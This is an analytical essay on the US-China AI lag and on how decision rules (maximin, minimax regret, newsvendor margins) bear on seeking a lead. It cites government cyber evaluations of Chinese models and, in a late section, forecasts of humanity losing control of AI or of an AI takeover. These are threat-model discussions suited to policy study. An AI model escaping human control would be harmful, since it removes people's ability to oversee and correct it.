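The last two rows cover different models and different skills, so they don't show that China halved its lag in six weeks. The lags were also measured at different times after launch. Epoch measured GLM-5.3's lag in October, two months after Z.ai launched it. At launch, the same scores would have put it roughly four months behind the American companies. Raschka assessed Kimi K3.1 Pro only a month after its release.

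Sullivan was talking about China, while Epoch and Raschka were ranking open-weight models. For now the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count. But a Chinese company could have a better model that it has not released, and then the open-weight lag would be longer than the actual American lead.

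The estimates are fairly consistent once we account for these differences. The best Chinese models that outsiders can test have mostly trailed the best American ones by three to eight months, and by less on the day a strong Chinese model is released. An insurance planner could use that range as a starting point, but not as the worst plausible case.

### Two surprises

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both shocked people who thought they knew how far behind China was. The two releases are useful for studying how estimates go wrong, because later evidence can be compared with what people believed before and just after each one.

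*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in late 2022 some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the best American models by Raschka's measure. The three-year estimate may well have been right in 2022, but anyone still relying on it by then had badly underestimated China.

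The reaction then went too far the other way. The fall in Nvidia's shares reflected a belief that China could now match American AI cheaply and with few chips. A lag of more than four months is a long way from parity, though, and when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models later in 2025, it found them behind American ones in performance, security and even cost. (By 2026 the point about cost had more behind it. V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.)

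Kimi K3 followed the same pattern with much more evidence. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the best American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

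Moonshot claimed that K3 performed comparably to the best American models available, such as Claude Fable, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A week after the release, the American and British testing centres, CAISI and UK AISI, published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries.

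McGuire takes the assessment to mean that K3 was "closer to six months behind" in cyber skills, but the assessment gives no lag in months, and its overall cyber score for K3 is based on the Chrome test alone. It also doesn't directly contradict Moonshot, since a model can be poor at hacking and excellent at other things. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain such a difference in skills. American companies stop their models from helping with attacks, so a Chinese company that trains on their outputs would find few examples of hacking to copy.

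General measures of K3 are better evidence against Moonshot's claim. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. It ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American companies had released newer models. So people overrated K3 at first, as they had R1. But if Raschka is right, the officials who had counted on a lead of at least six months had underrated China before K3 appeared.

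The joint assessment could also have misled people in the opposite direction. A planner who read in July that K3 could not take full control of a target might have concluded that Chinese models were still some way from dangerous hacking. Three weeks later, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Anthropic's study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete attacks on its own. In a controlled test, Epoch had it break into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in November.

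The assessment was correct about K3, but China has several leading laboratories, and Z.ai was presumably far along in developing GLM-5.3 when the testers published. A planner should worry about being surprised by a model like that, which already exists but which nobody outside the company has tested.

### What exists now and what comes next

Every comparison of released models leaves out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The actual American lead is the lead in released models plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. If released American models are six months ahead, and American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the actual lead is eight months. If the delays are instead one month for American companies and five for Chinese companies, the actual lead is two months. When both sides wait equally long, the lead in released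 models is the actual lead, however many secret models there are.

Both delays vary. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, while Z.ai planned to hold GLM-5.3 back for only two weeks. If Chinese companies have usually released their best models quickly, the American lead has been larger than the public figures suggest. That would change if Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic believes. Washington can ask American companies what they have, so it is mainly uncertain about the Chinese delay. Beijing is mainly uncertain about the American delay, which is a harder problem if American companies hold back more.

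Someone in a Chinese laboratory knows what its best unreleased model can do, and a good enough spy or inspector could find out. But no one, including the Chinese government, knows whether a Chinese team will discover a much better way to train models next spring. An inspector who had read every file in every Chinese laboratory could rule out a secret model today and still be wrong about how much progress China will make next year.

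A planner can learn a little about a rival's future progress from inspection. A laboratory with few chips will take longer to turn a new idea into a powerful model, so a planner who knows how many chips it has can estimate how fast, at most, a breakthrough could change the balance. Regular checks would also reveal a breakthrough sooner. But guarding against breakthroughs as well as hidden models will require a larger margin than guarding against hidden models alone, and better intelligence about the rival will do much less to reduce it.

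In her chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps treats the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives as the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during this period, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. More openness without more speed could satisfy both of them, although some formal models suggest that developers who know where their rivals stand may take less care.

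### Narrowing the range

Testing released models is the easiest way to reduce uncertainty, and it needs no agreement with China. Before K3's weights were released, Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the joint assessment to a few tests. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. More unpublished tests, and more effort to get the best performance from each model, would make the results more reliable. But the method depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. If they stop, the US government will know less and will have to allow for larger errors in its estimates.

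Monitoring chips and data centres does not depend on what companies publish. Large data centres are hard to hide, and satellite photographs helped settle a similar argument about Soviet missiles. Epoch already uses trade data to estimate how many chips each country imports, and has studied one of China's largest data centres in detail. Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad is harder to track. McGuire reports the White House's statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which a survey of data centres in China would not have found. Governments could require cloud companies in countries like Thailand to report very large customers, but customers can hide behind front companies.

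The third possibility is for the two governments to let each other verify how much computing power they use for their largest training runs. Each would declare its big data centres, let inspectors count the chips inside, and keep records of how the chips were used. The inspectors would compare these records with chip purchases and electricity use, and would need the right to visit undeclared sites. They would then be able to tell whether a rival was training a much larger model than it had admitted. They would learn less about what the model could do, and would miss a better method that needed little compute.

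Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, doubt that states would accept anything like this. Military and civilian AI often run on the same hardware and do the same things, so inspectors would have to look deep into military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or specific safety protocols. Companies that complied could charge governments more, get state help with the costs and keep access to valuable markets, while those that didn't would risk being shut out of those markets.

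The cartel might calm some fears, because a government could see which of its rival's systems were built for war. But it would do little to improve the estimate at the centre of the insurance argument, because a government can know that a system is military without knowing how good the best model in a laboratory is, or how many months ahead its makers are.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement with China. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, and that China would gain more from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. They add that there is little to inspect, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section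 containing this last argument.) Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips and other inputs, and to move as fast as possible.

This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what each side may build, since a state that keeps the treaty while its rival cheats will fall behind. It is less convincing against checks meant to provide information. One of their main examples is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. They write that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Enforcement failed, but a government that only wanted to know how far Germany had rearmed would have learned a good deal.

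Their own policy also depends on tracking chips, and they admit that some chips get past current enforcement. Tracking chips inside China would be harder than controlling sales to it, and China could show inspectors some data centres while hiding others. A planner could allow for this by estimating how much a rival could do without being caught. If inspectors might miss a data centre large enough to gain China two months, the worst plausible case has to include those two months, even if every site they visit is in order. The inspections would still be worth having if the planner would otherwise have to allow for six months.

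## How large a margin each decision rule recommends

A government that accepts the insurance argument still has to decide how much of the possible error in its estimate to cover. "Plan for the worst" can mean several different rules, and these can give different margins from the same facts.

An invented example shows how much the recommended margins can differ. Each month of margin adds one unit of loss for the government, whether or not it turns out to be needed. Each month of the rival's hidden progress beyond the margin adds two units. Analysts see an 80% chance that their estimate is right, a 15% chance that the rival is six months further along than they think, and a 5% chance that it is 12 months further along.

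| Margin | Loss if the estimate is right | Loss if the rival is 6 months further on | Loss if the rival is 12 months further on | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in a 1950 book. Here it recommends the 12-month margin, for which the loss is never more than 12.

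Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book, thought it too pessimistic to look only at the worst case. He suggested minimising the largest regret, where regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the option the planner would have chosen knowing the truth. This rule, minimax regret, recommends a margin of six months. A planner who minimises the expected loss, weighting each loss by its probability, would choose no margin.

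Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write all three rules in one notation. If action c brings welfare w(c, s) when the true state of the world is s, then

- maximin chooses the c with the highest minₛ w(c, s);
- minimax regret chooses the c with the lowest maxₛ [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where d runs over all the available actions;
- expected welfare chooses the c with the highest average of w(c, s), weighted by the probability of each s.

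They regard all three as reasonable. Decision theorists agree mainly on a weaker point, that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. An 18-month margin would fail that test here, because its loss is 18 in every case and the 12-month margin's loss is always 12.

People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), although the two agree only in special cases. They agree in this example if each month of shortfall adds ten units of loss instead of two. Both rules then give a margin of 12 months, while minimizing expected loss gives six. At 100 units a month, all three rules give 12. So the choice of rule matters most when falling behind is bad but not overwhelmingly worse than adding the margin.

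### Harsanyi's objection

In the simplest version of the insurance argument, a state should hold enough margin to cover E, the largest error it cannot reasonably rule out. This is the maximin rule, as long as a month of shortfall is worse for the state than a month of margin. The best-known objection to maximin is in Harsanyi's (1975) *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice.

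Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death on the way to Chicago, so it requires the New York job however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. Someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. Harsanyi objects that it makes behaviour depend entirely on a possible disaster, however improbable. Applied to AI, maximin would justify the same margin whether the chance that China has a secret model three years ahead is one in a million or one in three.

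Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but says this happens only where maximising expected utility would give nearly the same advice. In the example above, maximin and minimising expected loss both recommend the full margin once the loss from a month of shortfall reaches 100 units, so the case for a state buying it does not depend on maximin.

The job-seeker, however, knows that planes rarely crash. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends maximin for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. He rejects the common charge that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the charge presupposes probabilities that the planner doesn't have. But he thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". More often an official can give a range such as "above 1% but below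 5%", and if even the top of the range is low, Harsanyi's objection applies again.

The US government's uncertainty about existing Chinese models is bounded, because analysts can check their past estimates against what Chinese companies later released. Uncertainty about future breakthroughs is closer to Knightian uncertainty, in which probabilities can't be assigned. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is easiest to defend under that kind of uncertainty. But there is no obvious largest breakthrough to plan for, so maximin can't be used to calculate how many months of lead the US needs.

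Sunstein also points out that budgets are limited. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes and might run out of money before addressing a danger that was almost certain to arrive. Similarly, a secret Chinese lead in AI is only one of many threats that a defence ministry cannot rule out.

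### Precaution under limited conditions

Some defenders of precaution restrict maximin to cases where it looks sensible. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006, in an essay that Sunstein discusses at length. In one of Gardiner's examples, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would presumably take B. Gardiner borrows from Rawls three conditions that make this reasonable:

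- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about the gains that the cautious option gives up;
- the other options could end in a way the chooser could hardly accept.

He also requires the feared outcome to be realistic.

A margin of superiority probably meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, if Chinese domination is a credible result of falling behind. It only partly meets the condition about probabilities, for the reasons just given. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because the state must care little about lost chip sales, strained alliances and any extra risk of losing control of AI. A few months' margin that Washington could get by enforcing existing rules might meet this condition. "As large of a lead as possible" is much less likely to meet it, so Gardiner's principle supports a modest margin better than an open-ended one.

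Sunstein reduces the choice to how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what the planner loses by guarding against it. He compares an option whose results range from −5 to 10 with one whose results range from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first, which is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, and foolish if hardly anybody would notice it. An official can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Sunstein was blunter in an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), where he called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under four conditions. One of these is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable", in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend avoiding them anyway.

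Other philosophers doubt that a single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger versions of one principle. A rule that produces only a number of months will likewise leave out a state's other precautions, such as better locks on its laboratories.

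The recommended margin also depends on why a planner gives extra weight to bad cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from a policy of giving more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the policy is the better foundation for precaution. In the case of AI, a planner who dislikes unknown probabilities should accept a smaller margin as intelligence gathering improves the estimates, but one who gives more weight to bad outcomes would still want some protection against a risk known to be exactly 5%.

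### A margin from unequal costs

The insurance argument rests on the premise that underestimating a rival does more harm than overestimating it. A planner who minimises expected loss can turn that premise into a safety margin measured in months. This is a version of the standard newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

Let X be the error in the estimate, in months, which is positive when the rival is further along than analysts think. The state chooses a margin m. It loses u for each month of shortfall, where X exceeds m, and o for each month of excess, where m exceeds X. F is the cumulative distribution function of X, so F(m) is the probability that the error is no larger than m.

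Now suppose the state considers adding one more small step of margin. With probability 1 − F(m) it will turn out to need the extra protection, and it saves u per month. With probability F(m) it won't, and it wastes o per month. The step is worth taking as long as

u × (1 − F(m)) > o × F(m).

The best margin is where the two sides are equal, which gives

F(m) = u / (u + o).

Das, Dhara and Natarajan call this the critical fractile formula in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018). *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) reaches an equivalent result for people who use forecasts to choose a "level of protection", which is almost exactly the problem the state faces.

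The formula also applies to the opening example. An uncovered month there costs two units but saves the government the one unit it would have spent on coverage, so u and o are both 1 and F(m) should be one half. The estimate has an 80% chance of being right, so F(m) already exceeds one half at a margin of zero.

For a more realistic example, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four months, so that about two-thirds of estimates are within four months of the truth. These numbers are invented, because nobody has a long enough record of such estimates to measure their errors.

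| Cost of a month's shortfall to a month's excess | u / (u + o) | Margin, standard deviation 4 months | Margin, standard deviation 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 0.9 | 5.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 99:1 | 0.99 | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 999:1 | 0.999 | 12.4 months | 6.2 months |

A planner who uses the 9:1 ratio accepts a one-in-ten chance of falling short. At 99:1 the accepted chance is one in a hundred.

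Raising the cost ratio from 9:1 to 999:1 makes a shortfall 111 times as bad relative to an excess, but the margin grows only about two and a half times. The precision of the estimate matters more. Halving the standard deviation halves every margin, and a planner at 99:1 would have to lower the ratio to about 7:1 to save as many months. Two officials who disagree strongly about how dangerous China is might therefore choose similar margins if they trust the same estimate.

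The formula can also be used backwards, to find how much worse a shortfall must be than an excess to justify a given margin. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a standard deviation of four months, a 12-month margin is justified as insurance if a month of shortfall is about 740 times as bad as a month of excess. For 24 months, the ratio would have to be about a billion to one. At a ratio of 99:1, a margin of 12 to 24 months would require a standard deviation of about five to ten months. Anthropic also wants the lead for other purposes, so these figures don't refute its target, but insurance alone would justify 24 months only if the intelligence estimates were very poor or some other assumption changed.

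Under minimax regret, if the planner considers only margins of zero or more and the largest plausible error is E, the best margin is E × u / (u + o). If E is eight months, the margin is 7.2 months when the ratio of u to o is 9:1 and four months when it is 1:1, while maximin gives eight months in both cases. The minimax regret margin depends on how bad a shortfall is compared with an excess, but not on how likely a shortfall is.

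All of these calculations assume that the state's choice of margin does not affect the error, so they leave out any reaction by the rival. The newsvendor formula also assumes that each month of shortfall does the same harm, and the illustration assumes that very large errors almost never happen. Relaxing the last two assumptions can greatly change the recommended margin.

### Large errors and sudden losses

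Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four months, analysts would underestimate China by more than 16 months in only about one of every 30,000 estimates. Few people would expect a spy agency to be that accurate. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large errors are more common than that.

In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out what a seller should do who knows the average and the standard deviation of demand but not the shape of its distribution. His rule prepares for whichever distribution with that average and standard deviation would do the most harm. For an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and with η standing for u / (u + o), it gives

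m = (σ / 2) × (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η)).

With σ at four months, the margins are about 5.3, 19.7 and 63 months for the three cost ratios. The shape of the distribution hardly affects the margin at 9:1, but at 999:1 it changes the margin from about one year to more than five.

The harmful distributions behind these figures look odd. Against a margin of 19.7 months, the worst one has a 99% chance that the rival is very slightly behind the estimate and a 1% chance that it is almost 40 months ahead of it. Das and colleagues report that critics call such distributions unrealistic, but reply that the shop's order is what matters in practice, and that the order from Scarf's rule is also best for a smooth distribution with a very fat tail. In their tests, they mixed a small amount of a fat-tailed distribution into an ordinary one. When shortages were very costly, the robust order did better than the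 order based on the ordinary distribution alone.

In a milder case, the bell curve keeps 98% of the probability, and the other 2% goes to a hidden breakthrough that puts the rival 24 months further on. At 9:1 the best margin rises only from 5.1 to 5.6 months, because the planner can leave a 2% case uncovered. At 99:1 it jumps from 9.3 to 24 months, because that planner will accept no more than a 1% chance of falling short. The case for a very large margin therefore depends heavily on whether such a breakthrough has a 2% chance or a 0.5% chance, which is hard to determine from evidence.

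The losses may not be linear either. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) models both kinds of loss as growing with a power of the number of units. If both grow with the square, the 9:1 margin in the illustration falls from 5.1 to about 3.4 months, because the last months of a large margin add far more loss than the first. Losses may grow this way with export controls, since a government would probably start with the restrictions that allies mind least.

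Those who fear that superintelligence will be decisive have a different shape in mind, a loss that jumps at a threshold. Suppose that being behind at all costs a fixed amount J, whether by a week or a year, and nothing more. An extra step of margin then helps only if it moves the state across the line, so the best margin satisfies

J × f(m) = o × F(m),

where f is the probability density of the error, roughly the chance that it falls within the next month. If defeat is as bad as 10, 100 or 1,000 months of wasted margin, the illustrative normal error gives margins of about 2.9, 8.6 and 12.1 months.

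The recommended margin can depend as much on the threshold beyond which a state can't recover as on the size of the loss. If the state could recover from any shortfall of up to six months, the middle figure would drop from 8.6 months to about three. The premise that falling behind may be irreversible is therefore incomplete without a figure for how far behind a state can fall and still recover.

With a threshold, greater uncertainty can reduce the best margin. If defeat is as bad as 10 wasted months, doubling the standard deviation from four months to eight cuts the margin from 2.9 months to roughly zero. The possible errors are spread so widely that an extra month lowers the chance of defeat by too little to justify the extra time it might waste. If instead each month of error adds the same loss, more uncertainty always increases the best margin as long as u exceeds o. A strategist who says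 "we know so little that we need a bigger lead" is therefore assuming something about how the loss grows with the size of the error.

### Where maximin gets its limit

A normal distribution has no largest possible error. Under the illustrative numbers, a 30-month error is extremely unlikely but possible, and so is a 31-month error. Maximin would therefore raise the margin without end. The expected-loss rule always recommends a finite margin, even with Scarf's very fat tail, because the chance of needing another month eventually becomes too small to justify adding it.

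Maximin recommends a finite margin only if somebody decides which cases are plausible. If analysts discard the most extreme 1% of underestimates, the worst remaining case is 9.3 months, and if they discard only 0.1%, it is 12.4 months. The expected-loss rule gave the same margins at ratios of 99:1 and 999:1. An official who sets the worst plausible case at 9.3 months is therefore acting as if a shortfall were 99 times as bad as an excess, whether or not anyone has discussed that ratio.

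Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic has the same effect. Sunstein notes that this is puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign at least some probabilities. Dominitz and Manski find that a decision can "vary markedly" with the list of states the planner considers possible, so drawing up that list may affect the decision more than the choice of rule does. They warn against treating one uncertain belief as the only possibility, which they call "incredible certitude", and against a "nihilist" list so long that it ignores credible evidence. They add that abstract decision theory has provided no guidance on how to draw up the list.

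A defender of maximin could answer that facts can exclude a case without any probabilities. For instance, a laboratory cannot train a model on more chips than it can get. Dominitz and Manski favour this sort of reasoning, in which analysts start from weak assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and see how far those narrow the possibilities. For Chinese AI, such assumptions still leave a wide range, given smuggled chips and the chance of a better training method. To get from that range to a margin anyone would pay for, analysts have to judge that some of the remaining cases are too unlikely to matter.

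### Competing worst cases

So far the worst case has been a rival that is more advanced than it appears, but seeking a margin can also end in catastrophe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three dangers of racing: the other side might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who must either "risk omnicide or lose" might take the gamble.

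Under maximin, a planner compares the worst outcome of seeking a margin with the worst outcome of not seeking one. Suppose first that humans could lose control of AI only if there is a race, and that China would not build dangerous AI if the United States held back. Then the worst outcome of seeking a margin is human extinction, and the worst outcome of holding back is Chinese domination. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse has to hold back under maximin. Someone who agrees with the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" thinks domination is worse, and can still use maximin to argue for a margin.

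Suppose instead that China might build dangerous AI whatever the United States does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two states deciding whether to race, treats uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. Extinction is then the worst outcome whether or not the United States races. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Strong precautionary principles have a similar difficulty. They forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, which the Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* calls their most serious problem.

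A defender of superiority may reply that the probabilities differ, which is sensible and could well be correct, but gives up pure worst-case reasoning. On this view, Chinese laboratories exist, are a few months behind, and have surprised people before, whereas nobody has seen an AI system take over the world. The margin might make Chinese domination much less likely while making loss of control only slightly more likely. But the defender had asked the government to prepare for a hidden Chinese lead because it was possible, without waiting for evidence that it was likely. If low probability is a reason to discount loss of control, it is also a reason to discount a secret Chinese model a year ahead of anything American.

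Under a rule that uses probabilities, and considering only these two risks, seeking a margin is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm of domination (its probability multiplied by its severity) by more than it increases the expected harm of losing control. For someone who considers extinction ten times as bad as domination, a margin that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction has to reduce the risk of domination by more than ten points.

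Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its main figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the probability at 75% if development goes at full speed. The paper also uses 25%, which Samotsvety Forecasting gave for an AI takeover by 2100, and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Some of the spread comes from asking different questions, since a forecast that assumes a full-speed race should be higher than one that doesn't. The choice of figure still greatly affects the results of the paper's model, in which racing raises the probability of catastrophe, compared with coordination, by 69 percentage points with the 75% figure and by 21 points with the 25% figure.

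The defender can also deny that a margin makes loss of control more likely, arguing as Aschenbrenner did that a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence. They say it also seems to assume that Washington would care enough about safety to use the time. Either assumption might hold, but a planner committed to the worst case cannot rely on either.

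In the expected-loss formula, the danger of losing control belongs in o, the loss from each extra month of lead. If this danger made o 11 times as large, a ratio of 99:1 would fall to 9:1, and the illustrative margin would shrink from 9.3 months to 5.1.

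## How two states seeking margins drive each other upward

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 20 tonnes may design it to hold 40. This safety factor of two allows for bad steel, overloaded lorries and the engineer's own miscalculations. Making the bridge stronger does not increase the load. A margin of superiority works the same way, except that the load is the effort of a rival government, which can see the margin growing and try harder in response. The newsvendor formula does not account for the rival's response.

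### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has reason to fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", which starts a vicious circle even if none of them wants conquest. Worst-case planning was therefore part of the security dilemma from the start: one state's precautions lead another to plan for the worst and take precautions of its own.

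In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that a householder can bar the windows against burglars without making anyone else less secure, but that states have few such options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open in wartime, but such a navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that Germany faced no comparable risk because no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right to see the German fleet as a weapon against them, but often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

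Leaders who make this mistake can take a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Bible's line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis argues that leaders who reason this way will think that arming costs only money and that they can "play it safe" by arming more when in doubt. The last premise of the insurance argument, that the rival won't react much, rests on the same assumption.

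Chinese scholars know about the security dilemma too. 员欣依 (2015), a doctoral student at Peking University, wrote that such dilemmas were becoming more prominent in world politics and that Herz's theory could help resolve them. That doesn't show that China's leaders apply the idea to American AI, or to how their own AI affects Washington.

### Attack, defence and AI

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is worse at some times than at others. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar of fortification cancels more than a dollar of artillery, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next answer is smaller again, and the build-ups eventually stop. The other is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, states that want only to keep what they have can recognise each other and get some warning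 when a neighbour starts buying weapons for an attack.

The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike, because peaceful states then have to buy what an aggressor would buy. Jervis sees a significant resemblance to this situation in Europe before 1914. He thinks that for most of history the preparations have looked alike but defence has had the advantage, so states could be secure together if they did not ask for too much. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, stresses that competition and cooperation can therefore become much more or less attractive, even though the lack of a world government is constant.

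It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI will help attackers by inventing biological weapons or by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. In software, the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview finds flaws that an attacker could use, but the repairs it made possible in Firefox protect anyone who installs the update, in China as well as America. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) say in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable. They think the effect on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence.

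Telling offensive AI from defensive AI is harder still. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Some weapons are exceptions, such as the guns that Woodrow Wilson wanted to put only at the back of merchant ships so that they could not start a fight. But nobody has found an equivalent for a general-purpose model, which will find the same flaw whether the user wants to patch it or exploit it. Dodge and Hochberg say that the technology in AI weapons is indistinguishable from what ordinary business needs. They use this to argue against arms control, but it supports the fear of a spiral just as well, because a Chinese analyst looking at an American data centre has the same difficulty telling military from commercial technology.

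A rival can recognize some precautions as defensive more easily than others. Better laboratory locks and patched software stop it from stealing models without giving it anything new to fear, whereas chip controls work only by holding it back. A planner who wanted protection with the least provocation would therefore start with locks and patches and turn to chip controls last.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon system, but they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. A Chinese model that designs better batteries does not threaten the United States the way a German battleship threatened Britain. But a spiral requires only that each government treat the other's general progress in AI as military strength,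 as Washington, at least, already does.

### Two margins that cannot both exist

Let *a* and *b* be the capabilities of states A and B, measured in months of progress. A wants a margin of *m* over B, so it needs a − b ≥ m. B wants the same margin over A, so it needs b − a ≥ m. Adding the two conditions gives

(a − b) + (b − a) ≥ 2m.

The left side is zero, so this reduces to 0 ≥ 2m, which is false for any positive m. However much the two states spend, at least one will not get its margin.

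Two states can drive each other upward even if each wants only to be confident of parity. To be confident, each needs an estimated lead of E, the largest plausible error in its estimate. If both estimates happen to be correct, A needs a − b ≥ E and B needs b − a ≥ E. They cannot both succeed, because the two differences add up to zero. Better intelligence reduces the conflict but ends it only if E falls to zero.

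The two states may also want different margins. If A wants to lead by m₁ and B wants to lead by m₂, both can be satisfied only if m₁ + m₂ ≤ 0. For instance, A can have a three-month lead if B is willing to trail by three months.

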